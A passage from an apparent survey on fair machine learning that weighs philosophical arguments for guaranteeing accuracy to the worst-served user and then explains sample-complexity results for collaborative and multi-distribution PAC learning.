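One objection to premise 1 is that a single user's contribution is usually too small to affect a model with a million users. That is true of every user, but their combined contributions make the product possible. A more serious problem is that some people contribute nothing. A new user has supplied no data, and someone with a speech disorder may find recording exhausting. Under an argument from reciprocity, such people have no claim to guaranteed accuracy, although they may need it most.

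Premise 2 is plausible, but premise 3 doesn't follow from it. Developers can return a customer's money, which settles the debt without improving the model. Refunds help less when users gave data instead of money, and they don't help someone who needs the product and has no alternative.

Even when a refund is not enough, it is hard to say how much accuracy people must get in return for their data. Suppose a majority of 90% and a minority of 10% would each get 60% accuracy from models trained only on their own group's data. If the groups pool their data, developers can build a system with 80% accuracy for the majority and 75% for the minority, or one with 90% and 70%. Both groups gain under either system, and average accuracy is 79.5% under the first and 88% under the second.

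In his later work, Rawls used reciprocity to defend the option that is best for the less advantaged. Starting from equality, everyone gains until the less advantaged are as well off as they can be. Beyond that point, the better off gain only at the others' expense, so they should agree to stop. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that this reasoning depends on the order in which the options are considered. In the pooling example, someone who considered the system with 90% and 70% accuracy first could equally say that leaving it would benefit the minority at the majority's expense. If reciprocity means only that everyone gains compared with equality, it permits both systems, including the one with the higher average.

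Otsuka thinks that a different account of reciprocity, which considers whether particular people are worse off than they could have been, does support Rawls's principle. This brings the fifth argument close to Scanlon's. Without some such addition, reciprocity supports providing a product that works but doesn't settle what more is owed. The developers in the example owe the one user ten points if those points make the product work, and otherwise a refund or some other help.

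### From film suggestions to medical dictation

Suppose first that the model suggests films, and that guaranteeing accuracy to one user would spare them 100 poor suggestions a year but give each of a million other people ten more. These are small gains and losses. Nobody faces an outcome they could not accept, so Rawls's reasons for guarding against the worst do not apply. Giving priority to the worse off adds little, because bad film suggestions hardly make anyone badly off. The one user can find films in other ways, so the arguments from sufficiency and reciprocity support a refund at most. Scanlon's comparison of complaints still favours the one user, whose loss without the guarantee would be ten times what anyone else would lose with it. This seems a poor reason to annoy a million people. When every complaint is minor, developers could reasonably choose the model with the smaller total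 loss.

Suppose that the users are doctors and the 1,000 cases are the drug names and doses that each dictates in a year. The higher stakes give more weight both to the errors avoided for the worst-served doctor and to the additional errors. If one error in a million escapes notice and seriously harms a patient, ten million additional errors would harm about ten patients a year. Avoiding 100 errors a year for the worst-served doctor would prevent one such harm in 10,000 years.

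A fair choice has to include the patients because the system affects them, even though they are not users. People behind a veil that hides whether they are doctors or patients would have good reason to want fewer errors overall. On the priority view, a seriously harmed patient is much worse off than a doctor with a poor dictation system. Scanlon's argument depends on when one assesses the complaints. After the harm occurs, ten patients have complaints far stronger than the doctor's, but beforehand each patient faces only a minute additional risk, which the doctor's complaint might outweigh. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about which assessment is right.

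Higher stakes strengthen the case for guaranteeing every user a minimum accuracy. For example, a doctor who cannot type may be unable to work without dictation. But raising the system's accuracy on this doctor's drug names from 60% to 70% would not make it good enough for medical use, since it would still get 30% of them wrong. A separate model or a human transcriber might be good enough, and neither would lower anyone else's accuracy.

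### Low accuracy and low welfare

All five arguments concern how well people's lives go, or what others owe them, while the guarantees concern accuracy. The user with the lowest accuracy may not be the worst off. For example, a rich film critic with unusual taste may get worse suggestions than a poor family with common taste. In the example with a million users, suppose that 1% of the others, or 10,000 people, are worse off in life than the one user. They would lose 10,000 points in total, and the priority view would give each of those points more weight than any of the ten that the one user gains.

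One reply is to measure benefits directly. Hertweck and colleagues compare how much utility people get from a system's decisions, rather than the system's error rates. Rigobon assumes that a person's loss under the model equals the harm to that person, and says that the suitable measure of harm depends on the application. Such measures can change the result. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% does not help someone who would still rather type, but it could allow someone who cannot type to keep a job.

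Developers seldom know enough about users' lives to do this, and users may not want them to. A second reply is that developers are responsible for their product, not for everything that happens to its users. A hospital, for example, does not give rich patients worse care to make up for their wealth. This reply fits Scanlon's argument and the argument from reciprocity, which concern what developers owe the people they deal with. It does not help an argument from priority, which depends on the worst-served user being worse off overall.

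In some applications, low accuracy is a reasonable, though imperfect, sign of who is disadvantaged. In speech recognition, for example, it often goes with a disability that makes other things harder too, as it does for people with severe dysarthria.

### One system and the whole society

Rawls's conception of fairness concerns the basic structure of society, which includes the constitution, the courts, property, the economy and the family (Prindle Institute, 2026). He did not write about products. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (Michelson, 2023) adds that he described an ideal society, so applying his principles to present conditions takes further argument. Rawls also gave basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity precedence over helping the least advantaged. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), he wanted to prioritise the total or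 average benefit of a group that includes more than the worst off, so a guarantee for the single worst-served user is stricter than anything he proposed.

A further problem is that a principle can hold in every system and still fail overall. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, raised it for Rawls's principle, and *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, agrees that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair. Suppose that Ana and Ben both use a dictation system and a search engine, and that the developers of each can choose between two designs:

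| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation, design 1 | 70% | 95% |
| Dictation, design 2 | 72% | 72% |
| Search, design 1 | 95% | 70% |
| Search, design 2 | 72% | 72% |

If each team maximises the lowest accuracy, both choose design 2, and Ana and Ben each average 72% over the two products. Each would average 82.5% if both teams chose design 1, so protecting the worst-served user of each product leaves both users worse off overall.

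This result depends on Ana and Ben each being the worse served in one of the products. If Ana were the worse served in both, design 1 would give her 70% twice and design 2 would give her 72% twice, so the separate choices would also help her overall. People with severe dysarthria are closer to this situation, because all eight commercial speech recognisers in the audit by Alsayegh and Masood made far more errors on severe than on mild dysarthria. The objection is stronger for products that serve different people badly for unrelated reasons.

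Supporters of Rawls can also apply his principle to the rules that govern companies instead of to each product. The philosopher Freeman and other scholars argue that Rawls's principles should help to shape private law, such as contract law. On that view, lawmakers could ask what duties speech companies should have towards disabled customers, given those customers' alternatives and the burden on everyone else. Rawls's principle might then support a legal minimum for important services without requiring the min-max objective in every model.

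The veil of ignorance can still serve as a test of impartiality for a single product, as it did in the tree-harvesting experiments. But people choosing behind the veil would know that the product is one of many, that they can stop using it, and roughly how many people it serves badly. This knowledge weakens the case for considering only the worst outcome. The objection applies less to the arguments from complaints and reciprocity because they do not start from the justice of a whole society.

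### Levelling down and minimum rates

Critics often treat guarantees for the worst-served users as a demand for equality, and object that developers can meet that demand by making the product worse. In the example, lowering accuracy for a million users from 95% to 60% would make accuracy equal for everyone and help nobody. Hertweck and colleagues point out that even making both of two people worse off can make them equal.

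Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that levelling down is a real problem in research on fair machine learning. It harms people and so needs a justification, but researchers in the field do not do the measurement, reporting or analysis that could provide one. The three propose "levelling up" instead. Developers would decide how much harm is acceptable and then impose minimum rate constraints, which require the model to reach a set level of performance for every group. For instance, a screening model might have to detect at least 90% of cancers in each group. If it detects 95% in one group and 80% in another, the developers have to raise the second figure, and lowering the first would not help them meet the constraint.

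Some egalitarians have reasons to care about the gap itself. O'Neill argues that inequality is bad mainly because of its effects, such as stigma, domination and loss of self-respect. A public telephone service that understands people with speech disorders less well than everyone else could make them feel like second-class citizens, even if its accuracy for them were just good enough. This is a reason to narrow the gap, but providing human operators for those who need them would show more respect than making the service misunderstand everyone else too.

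The min-max objective differs from equality because it depends only on the worst-served user's accuracy, not on the gaps between users. If one user gets 60% accuracy and a million others get more, lowering the million to 60% would make everyone equal but would not raise the lowest accuracy, so min-max never requires it. Leximin, which breaks ties in the lowest accuracy by comparing the next lowest, rules it out.

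Min-max and leximin can both require large sacrifices for small gains. Under either objective, developers should lower a million users from 95% to 61% accuracy if that raises the worst-served user from 60% to 60.1%. This is not levelling down, since one user gains, but much the same objection applies. A minimum accuracy rate avoids this problem when every user already meets it, because improving accuracy for the worst-served users then has no special priority. If the minimum were 60%, the developers could leave the model as it is. If it were 65%, they would have to help the worst-served user even if a million others each lost a percentage point, unless they could do so in another way, such as by collecting more of that user's data.

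## How much data it takes to serve every user

Collecting more data from badly served users can make a model better for them without making it worse for anyone else. However, training a separate model for each of a thousand users takes a thousand times as much data as training one. Learning theorists have shown that sharing data between users can eliminate most of the extra data needed to give each user an accurate model, if everyone agrees on the right answer to every input and the labels contain no mistakes. The saving shrinks when labels are noisy or users disagree, and in the worst cases it disappears.

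### Probably approximately correct learning

Theorists usually count the examples a learning algorithm needs using the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The developers choose a tolerable error ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ. The algorithm must then, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a classifier whose error is at most ε.

Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever a number x is above some unknown threshold. The developers draw n examples and set their threshold at the smallest x labelled "yes". Their classifier is wrong only between the true threshold and that x. Its error can exceed ε only if none of the n examples fall in the stretch just above the true threshold that contains a share ε of the cases. The probability of this is (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 5%, 59 examples are enough to keep this probability below δ = 5%. For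 ε = 2.5%, it takes 119, so halving the error roughly doubles the number of examples.

More flexible sets of rules need more examples. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible combination of labels. Threshold rules have d = 1. They can give a single input either label, but no threshold says "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger. Rules that say "yes" inside an interval have d = 2, and rules that compare a weighted sum of p features with a cut-off have d = p + 1. If some rule in the set is always right, the number of examples needed is

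O( (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε )

where O means "at most a constant times". Leaving out the logarithms, one user therefore costs about d/ε examples.

### Sharing data among users who agree

*Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) extended this framework to k users. Each user has a different distribution of inputs, but the same unknown rule gives the right answer for all users. One example in the paper is a group of hospitals that want to predict the same disease in different kinds of patients. Every user must get a classifier with an error of at most ε, and the algorithm must succeed for all k users at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

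Separate training takes about dk/ε examples. The algorithm that Blum and colleagues propose may also give different users different classifiers, but it trains each one on pooled data:

1. Draw examples in equal proportions from all users who do not yet have a classifier, and learn one whose average error over these users is at most ε/4.
2. Test it on fresh examples from each of these users.
3. Give it to every user for whom its test error is at most 3ε/4, and release them.
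4. Start again with the remaining users.

Step 1 needs about the same amount of data however many users are in the pool. The shared rule is correct for every user, so it is correct on the mixture of their data, and the bound for a single user applies to the mixture. If half or more of the users had an error above ε/2, the average error would exceed ε/4. A classifier with an average error of at most ε/4 therefore has an error of at most ε/2 for more than half of the users.

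The developers do not know which users have an error of at most ε/2, so they have to test everyone. A large enough test passes users whose true error is at most ε/2 and fails those whose true error is above ε. Users in between may pass or fail, and either result is acceptable because their error is within the limit. With ε = 5%, the pooled classifier has an average error of at most 1.25%, more than half of the users have an error of at most 2.5%, and the pass mark is a measured error of 3.75%.

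Each round more than halves the number of users who still need a model, so about log₂ k rounds serve everyone. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total is about (d + k)/ε examples, compared with dk/ε for separate training. Blum and colleagues define the overhead as the number of examples needed to serve all users divided by the number needed to serve one. The overhead is k for separate training, but for their algorithm it grows only with the logarithm of k as long as k is not much larger than d.

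The reduction in data depends on choosing whom to sample based on earlier results. If the developers had to fix the whole sample in advance, the amount of data needed would rise back to about dk/ε, as Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) note in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*. The algorithm also assumes that users supply honest data.

### An example with 1,024 users

Suppose there are 1,024 users, and 10,000 examples are enough to train a classifier for any one of them. Training a separate classifier for each user takes 1,024 × 10,000, or about 10.2 million examples. A pooled classifier must have a quarter of the error, which takes about four times the data, or 40,000 examples per round. Each round produces a classifier that is accurate enough for more than half of the remaining users, so at most 511 remain after one round, 255 after two and none after ten. The ten rounds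 take 400,000 examples in total.

The developers run at most 1,024 + 511 + 255 + … + 1 = 2,037 tests, which take about a million examples at 500 examples each. The total is about 1.4 million examples, roughly a seventh of what separate training needs, and testing uses 72% of them.

Tests of 500 examples are too small for a strict guarantee. With ε = 5%, users pass if the classifier makes at most 18 errors on their test, and a user whose true error is 5% would pass about 9% of the time. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou (2018), in *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning*, derive a test size that provably works for all users at once:

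(32/ε) × ln(k/δ′)

Here δ′ is the probability of failure allowed in one round. With δ′ = 0.5%, the formula gives about 7,800 examples per test, so 2,037 tests would take 16 million examples, more than separate training needs. The comparison is a little unfair to sharing, because the 10,000 examples for separate training are a practical figure and not a strict bound. Sharing saves the most data when the model is complex, because the number of examples needed to train a classifier grows with d and the number needed to test one does not.

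Sharing can also require a few users to supply much more data than the others. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, point out that with their algorithms for this problem, one user may have to supply up to about k times as much data as the average user. In the example above, someone who fails nine tests is alone in the tenth pool and has to supply all 40,000 of its examples. Including the earlier pools and the ten tests, this person supplies about 69,000 examples, while the average user supplies fewer than 1,400. A classifier trained only for this person would have needed 10,000.

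The developers can limit the burden by switching to separate training once only seven users are left. Nobody then supplies more than about 19,000 examples, and the total falls slightly. But the people who are hardest to serve still supply the most data, and some of them, like the German speaker with dysarthria, find this hard.

### One classifier for everyone

Sometimes all users must get the same classifier. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou give the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults in rich and poor neighbourhoods and must, for fairness, judge all applicants by one standard. The algorithm above produces up to log₂ k classifiers, and there is no obvious way to merge them. It stops sampling from users once it releases them, so classifiers from later rounds may be wrong on most of those users' inputs. If only the first of ten classifiers suits a user, a vote among the ten will usually go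 against it.

Blum and colleagues solve this by continuing to sample from every user. In each round they group users by how many of the classifiers so far have been too inaccurate for them, and they train the next classifier on examples from every group. The new classifier can then be too inaccurate for only a small part of each group, so very few users accumulate many inaccurate classifiers. By the end, more than 60% of the classifiers have an error of at most ε/6 for any given user. The final classifier gives each input the label that most of the classifiers assign to it.

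The majority vote is wrong on an input only if at least half of all the classifiers are wrong on it. Fewer than 40% are bad for this user, so more than 10% of all the classifiers must be good ones that are wrong on that input. That is at least a sixth of the good ones. Each good classifier is wrong on at most a share ε/6 of the user's cases, so by Markov's inequality, a sixth or more of them are wrong together on at most a share 6 × ε/6 = ε of those cases. The vote therefore meets the limit for every user.

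This method takes many more rounds. For 1,024 users, the formula in the paper gives 130 classifiers, and the overhead grows with the square of log k. In 2018, Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, and independently Chen and colleagues, reduced the overhead to log k by giving extra weight to users for whom earlier classifiers were not accurate enough. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou's version needs 50 classifiers for 1,024 users. In theory, serving everyone with one classifier takes about as much data as serving them with several, provided the users agree on the right answers.

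Chen and colleagues also tested the idea on real and simulated data. They divided 19,020 simulated telescope readings among ten sources and counted how many examples each method needed to bring every source's error below a limit in at least 90 of 100 runs. When they divided the readings at random, pooling equal amounts from all sources took the fewest examples, because the other methods had to spread their data over several classifiers. When nine sources were identical and the tenth was very different, pooling did much worse than reweighting. The sources in these tests were few and artificial. The researchers did not calculate d for their decision trees, because it is hard to compute and usually gives only a very loose bound on the examples needed. For the same reason, the formulas are better for comparing methods than for predicting how much data a large neural network will need.

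### Why the logarithm remains

Blum and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor of log k in general. In their hard case, each user has, with probability 1/2, one private input that no other user meets. If a user has one, it makes up a share 2ε of that user's cases, and the rest are a trivial input that everyone shares. The correct label for each private input is set by a separate coin flip, so other users' data contain no information about it.

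A classifier that gets a private input wrong has an error of 2ε for its user, which is over the limit. The developers must either see the input or become confident that the user does not have it. After n examples, a private input remains unseen with probability (1 − 2ε)^n. With one user, the developers can stop once this probability falls to about δ. With k users, they have k chances to fail, so the probability for each user must fall to about δ/k, and the number of examples per user grows with ln(k/δ).

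The exact result is that any algorithm needs, on average, at least

3k ln(9k / (10δ)) / (20ε)

examples for the hardest cases. For 1,024 users and ε = δ = 5%, this is about 30,000. The rules in this construction have a VC dimension of k, so a single user would cost on the order of k/ε. The lower bound is larger by a factor of log k, which matches the algorithm.

The answer is less clear when d is much larger than k, as with a complex model for a few users. Chen and colleagues state a lower bound in which log k multiplies d as well. However, *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) lists whether log k must multiply d as an open problem, and *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions* (Deng and Qiao, 2024) still treats it as open. If it does not have to, adding users requires very little extra data whenever d accounts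 for most of the data needed.

### Noisy labels make testing expensive

The results so far assume that every label is right. In practice people make mistakes, and a user's choice between two responses is partly random. Hanashiro and colleagues study users who share one best rule but whose labels differ from it with some probability below one half, called the noise rate. If a user picks the response they generally prefer in three out of four choices, their noise rate is 25%.

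Noise at a fixed rate like this hardly changes the number of examples needed for learning, which stays at about d/ε, but testing needs many more cases. Without noise, a perfect classifier makes no errors, so 59 test cases without an error are good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. At a noise rate of 25%, even a perfect classifier disagrees with a quarter of the labels, and the developers have to distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 30%. With 59 cases, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points, which is larger than that 5-point difference. With 400 cases, it is 2.2 points.

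In general, the number of test cases per user grows as 1/ε without noise and as 1/ε² with noise. For ε = 0.05, that gives 20 and 400 cases, or 20,000 and 400,000 for 1,000 users. These figures leave out the constants and logarithmic factors that a strict guarantee adds.

Developers can also test a classifier by comparing it with one trained on the user's own data. They score both on the same noisy labels, so most of the noise cancels out and the comparison takes only about 1/ε examples. Training the second classifier takes about d/ε examples, which is less than 1/ε² if the model is simple. But once the second classifier is accurate, the developers can give it to the user and no longer need the shared one.

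Hanashiro and colleagues prove that there is no third way that is substantially cheaper. Testing all k users costs on the order of

k × min(1/ε², d/ε)

An algorithm that reliably gives every user a nearly optimal classifier needs roughly as many examples as testing requires, even if it skips the tests. This is because developers can use its classifiers to test any others with only about k/ε more examples.

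Their hard case for a simple model has one common input and d² rare ones. Either the best answer is always "no", or it is "yes" for d of the rare inputs, chosen at random. Always answering "no" is optimal in the first case and has an error ε above the optimum in the second. The rare inputs seldom repeat, and a single noisy "yes" is weak evidence, so it takes about d/ε examples to tell the two cases apart. If at most one of the k users has any "yes" inputs and nobody knows which, the developers need that many examples from every user.

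The table compares the costs for 1,000 users and ε = 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| | Simple model (d = 10) | Complex model (d = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Sharing, no noise | 20,200 | 40,000 |
| Sharing, noisy labels | 200,000 | 420,000 |

When labels are noisy, sharing does not reduce the data needed for the simple model. It still reduces the data needed for the complex model by 98%, although that model needs ten times as much data as it would without noise. Sharing starts to help when d exceeds about 1/ε, which is 20 in this example. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The proof of the lower bound assumes a noise rate of 25% and requires both d and 1/ε to be at least 40 million, though the algorithms that nearly match the bound have no such restriction.

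### When nobody knows the best possible error

Developers can use 25% as the benchmark in these tests only if they know the noise rate. Often they do not, and they want to limit each user's regret to ε instead. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this requires additional examples, at least on the order of k√d/ε. For 1,000 users, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this term is about 630,000 examples, more than the total for sharing with noisy labels in the table.

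A high error has two possible explanations. Suppose a classifier always predicts "no" and is wrong on nearly half of a user's rare cases. The user may label all of these cases inconsistently, so that no classifier can do much better, or may consistently label some inputs "yes" and others "no". The overall share of "yes" labels can be the same either way, so the developers need several of the user's labels for the same input to tell which explanation is right.

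If d rare inputs together make up a share ε of the cases, the developers need about √d rare cases before any input repeats, for the same reason that a room of 23 people probably contains two with the same birthday. Each rare case takes about 1/ε examples to find, which gives √d/ε per user. The true requirement may be higher, and Hanashiro and colleagues leave open whether it rises to kd/ε, in which case sharing would not reduce the data needed even for complex models.

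The theorem assumes that inputs arrive at random. Developers who can ask a user the same question again don't have to wait for it to recur by chance, so limiting regret may take less data for reward models than for a service that only observes what its users do.

When no allowed rule fits everyone well and the errors do not behave like random noise, the usual goal is a single classifier whose largest per-user error is within ε of the lowest possible. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, the best algorithms need about (d + k)/ε² examples, or 800,000 for k = 1,000 users with d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05. Training a separate classifier for each user, without any assumption about the noise, would take about dk/ε², or 400 million. But like any error limit shared by all users, the single classifier's guarantee gives little protection to those who are easy to serve.

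An algorithm that chooses which inputs to have labelled still needs labels for each user. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang, 2025) shows that, for algorithms that must return one of the allowed rules, the number of labels needed includes an unavoidable term of kν/ε², where ν is the lowest worst-case error any such rule can reach. This term is zero when ν is zero, and 100 labels per user when ν is 25% and ε is 0.05.

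### Users who want different answers

People also disagree systematically, particularly about which of two responses is better. If they disagree often enough, the algorithm for pooled data fails at its first step, because no single classifier has an average error as low as ε/4.

Deng and Qiao replace the single rule with m rules. For each user, at least one of the m has an error of at most ε, but the developers know neither the rules nor which user follows which. For a fixed ε and δ, the number of examples needed is on the order of

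m × d × log(k/m) + k × log k

The resulting classifiers have an error of at most 8ε. More data can reduce the factor of 8 to any constant above 1. The developers do not need to know m. They can start with a small guess and increase it until the method succeeds, which increases the amount of data needed by only a constant factor.

With 1,000 users, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the cost without logarithms is (md + k)/ε:

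| Number of rules | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 220,000 |
| 100 | about 2 million |
| 1,000 | about 20 million |

Sharing reduces the data needed by about 99% if there are ten kinds of taste, but not at all if every user has a unique taste.

The method treats the user's identity as part of the input. It searches for a combined rule made up of m ordinary rules and a list of which user follows which. One combined rule is then nearly right for everyone, so Deng and Qiao can adapt the earlier algorithm for users who all fit one rule. Combined rules are more flexible than ordinary ones and have a higher VC dimension. Learning the m rules adds a term to the data requirement that grows with m × d, and working out which rule each user follows adds a smaller amount per user.

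Deng and Qiao also prove that the dependence on m is largely unavoidable. If the users fall into m groups of equal size with unrelated rules, data from one group are no help in learning the others' rules. The total data needed is therefore at least on the order of m times the amount needed to serve one group of k/m users.

Even with enough data, finding the rules can take a computer too long. The obvious method is to try every way of dividing the users among the rules, but with 1,000 users and ten rules, there are up to 10^1,000 assignments. Deng and Qiao show that finding rules that fit all the data is NP-hard for three or more rules, and for some sets of possible rules, even for two. NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that is fast in every case.

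The search is hard partly because users see different inputs. If a classifier trained for Ana fails for Ben, he may follow a different rule, or he may follow the same rule but see inputs that Ana never does. When all users draw their inputs from the same distribution, only the first explanation is possible, because a classifier that is accurate for Ana is about equally accurate for anyone who shares her rule. For this case, Deng and Qiao give a fast algorithm that trains at most m classifiers and needs about (md + k)/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Developers of reward models can often give users the same input distribution by showing everyone prompts and responses from the same collection.

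Another fast algorithm works for sets of rules in which any contradiction shows up in two examples. It draws a line between two users whenever no single rule fits both users' data, then colours the users so that no line joins two of the same colour. Users with the same colour can share a rule. With two rules, this takes hardly any extra data. With three, the known fast colouring methods may use more colours than necessary, and the data needed rises by a factor of about k^0.2 for k users, which is about 4 for 1,000 users.

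These results for several rules assume that labels are almost free of noise, since some rule must have an error of at most ε for each user. Preference data usually contain both disagreement and noise. Testing under noise still requires as many comparisons when developers allow for m different rules, because they must also be prepared for all users to share one. For a complex reward model and a margin of five points, the requirement is on the order of 400 comparisons from each user. Barreto and colleagues needed only about 30 to fit a simulated user's weights, so fitting a model to someone's taste can take far fewer comparisons than confirming that it serves them well.

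## Algorithms that sample more from users with high error

The release-and-repeat algorithm stops sampling a user once one of its classifiers is accurate enough for that user. If no allowed model is accurate enough for everyone, the algorithm may never stop sampling some users. Other algorithms keep sampling from all users but weight them so that those with high error supply more of the next examples. These algorithms need far less data than separate training if the developers can go back to users several times. Developers can also apply the weights to data they already have, which avoids collecting more data but is less reliable.

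### Training as a game

The min-max objective describes a game between two players. One picks a model h, and the other, the adversary, picks a weight w_i for each user, with the weights adding up to 1:

minimise over h: max over w of Σ w_i e_i(h)

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so for any model, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the user with the highest error, which makes the average equal to that user's error. As in the game that Cousins describes, limiting the adversary's choice of weights leads to milder objectives such as tail averages.

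In the earlier example with a single parameter θ, group A's best value is 0, group B's is 1, and the loss is the squared distance from the group's best value. If group B has weight w, the model player's best reply is θ = w. When w is 0.1, which is B's share of the data, B's loss is 0.81 and A's is 0.01, so the adversary raises w. If w exceeds 0.5, A has the higher loss, so the adversary lowers w. The game settles at θ = w = 0.5, where both losses are 0.25, so the average loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

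If the adversary and the model each gave the best reply to the other's last move, they would never converge. The adversary would put all the weight on B, the model would move to θ = 1, the adversary would switch to A, and so on. Practical algorithms therefore change the weights gradually and combine the models from many rounds.

### Doubling the weight of users who fail

Chen and colleagues use the following algorithm when one unknown rule is right for all k users:

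1. Give every user a weight of 1.
2. Draw examples from users in proportion to their weights, and learn a classifier with an average error of at most ε/120 on this mixture.
3. Test it on fresh examples from each user, and double the weight of every user for whom its measured error is above ε/6.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 10 ln k rounds. The final classifier is a vote among the classifiers from all rounds.

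Suppose there are four users, each with a weight of 1, and three classifiers in a row fail only the fourth user. That user's weight doubles each time, to 2, 4 and then 8, so their share of the next sample rises from 25% to 2/5 = 40%, 4/7 = 57% and 8/11 = 73%. If the next classifier works for the fourth user but fails the other three, the other three users' weights double to 2 and the fourth user's share drops to 8/14 = 57%.

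The proof compares how fast one user's weight and the total weight can grow. The classifier's average error on the mixture is at most ε/120, so by Markov's inequality, users with an error above ε/12 hold at most 10% of the weight. If the tests are reliable, only these users can fail, so the total weight grows by at most 10% per round. The weight of a user who failed in 30% of the rounds would grow faster, by about 23% per round on average. With 1,024 users there are 69 rounds, after which this user's weight would be about 1.7 million. But the total weight cannot exceed about 740,000, so no user can fail that often. At least 70% of the classifiers therefore suit any given user, which is enough for the vote to have an error of at most ε.

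Making every test reliable for all users at once requires larger tests as the number of users grows. Chen and colleagues show that the algorithm still works if each test has a 1% chance of giving the wrong result, because a few wrong weights matter little over many rounds. The test size then no longer depends on the number of users. Their proof needs nearly 20,000 rounds for 1,024 users and δ = 5%, but they did not try to keep its constants small, and they tuned the constants for their experiments.

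### When no model is perfect

If even the best model makes errors for some users, there is no natural error threshold for deciding whether the model is accurate enough for a given user. The usual solution is to multiply each user's weight by exp(η e_i) after every step, where e_i is the user's measured error and η is a small constant, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. This raises the weight of users with higher errors relative to the others without needing a threshold.

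In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) used this update in an algorithm that needs about (d + k)/ε² examples for the min-max objective, the figure given in the previous section. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. For 1,000 users, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, that is 800,000 examples, whereas two earlier algorithms needed about 21 million and 160 million.

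Keeping old examples reduces the number that developers must collect. A user with weight w_i must have supplied about w_i (d + k)/ε² examples, so the developers collect more only when the weight reaches a new high. The total therefore depends on the sum of the highest weights each user reaches. This sum could be as large as k if each user in turn held all the weight, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it grows no faster than the eighth power of a logarithm. For 1,000 users with ε = δ = 5%, the proven bound is far above k. The theorem therefore describes how the requirement grows for very large k, but developers cannot use it to estimate how many examples they need.

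*The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same bound at about the same time. Its method discards poor models recursively and can take exponential computing time. Zhang's 2025 paper, which is mainly about choosing which examples to label, refined the bound to about (d + k)(ν + ε)/ε², where ν is the lowest worst-case error that any allowed model can achieve. In the example with 1,000 users, this is 40,000 examples for ν = 0, 80,000 for ν = 5% and 240,000 for ν = 25%. When the best model is only slightly imperfect, training therefore needs far fewer examples than the general formula gives.

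The algorithm outputs a random mixture of the models from training. The system draws one of them for each case, so a user who asks the same question twice may get different answers. Requiring a single deterministic model from the allowed set can raise the number of samples needed to about dk/ε², as many as separate training needs. Hanashiro and colleagues add that replacing the random choice with a fixed one is computationally hard.

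### How many rounds of collection are needed

All these algorithms use earlier results to choose whom to sample next. That is easy if the data are already on a server, but slow if the developers have to recruit people and record them again. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore count rounds, where a round is a batch of data that the developers choose before seeing any of it. The table gives their results for a rule that is right for everyone, leaving out constants and logarithms, with 1,024 users, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05.

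| Rounds | Examples needed | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dk/ε | 20 million |
| 3 | (d√k + k)/ε | 660,000 |
| about log k | (d + k)/ε | 40,000 |

Going from one round to three removes about 97% of the data. Further rounds still help, but three may be enough when each one is expensive.

Their algorithm is a form of boosting, which combines imperfect classifiers by a vote. With many rounds, each classifier can be inaccurate for a fair number of users because later ones can make up for it, but with few rounds each must be accurate for nearly everyone, which requires a lower average error and more data. Running r rounds takes on the order of k^(2/r) × d/ε examples, plus the k/ε for testing. By this formula, reaching √k takes four rounds, but Haghtalab and colleagues achieve it in three with a more elaborate form of boosting.

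The proof that algorithms with few rounds must use many examples relies on users who differ in difficulty. In a small version, 89 of 100 users need 10 examples each, ten need 100 each, and one needs 1,000. Nobody knows which users are the difficult ones, and one user's data don't help with any other user. The developers cannot tell the hardest user from the ten of medium difficulty until they have about 100 examples from each.

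| Plan | Total examples |
|---|---|
| One round: 1,000 from everyone | 100,000 |
| Two rounds: 100 from everyone, then 1,000 from the last user | 11,000 |
| Two rounds: 10 from everyone, then 1,000 from each of the 11 others | 12,000 |
| Three rounds: 10 from everyone, 100 from each of 11 users, 1,000 from the last | 3,100 |

With two rounds, the developers must skip one of the three steps and take too much data from many users. The general proof uses r + 1 levels of difficulty, so any plan with r rounds skips a step. It gives a minimum of about d × k^(1/r), which leaves a gap between the exponents 1/r and 2/r.

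Much less is known when no model is perfect. For k users, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues adjusts its sample about (log k)/ε² times, or roughly 2,800 times when k = 1,000 and ε = 0.05. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this to about √k rounds, or 32, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their version collects more data from each user than it currently needs and collects again only when the users' weights have grown too large for the stored data. It is not known whether a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically could be enough. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the usual approach cannot achieve this when ε is very small, because it uses data only to find the best model for a mixture of users and to measure that model's errors.

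### Choosing which cases to label

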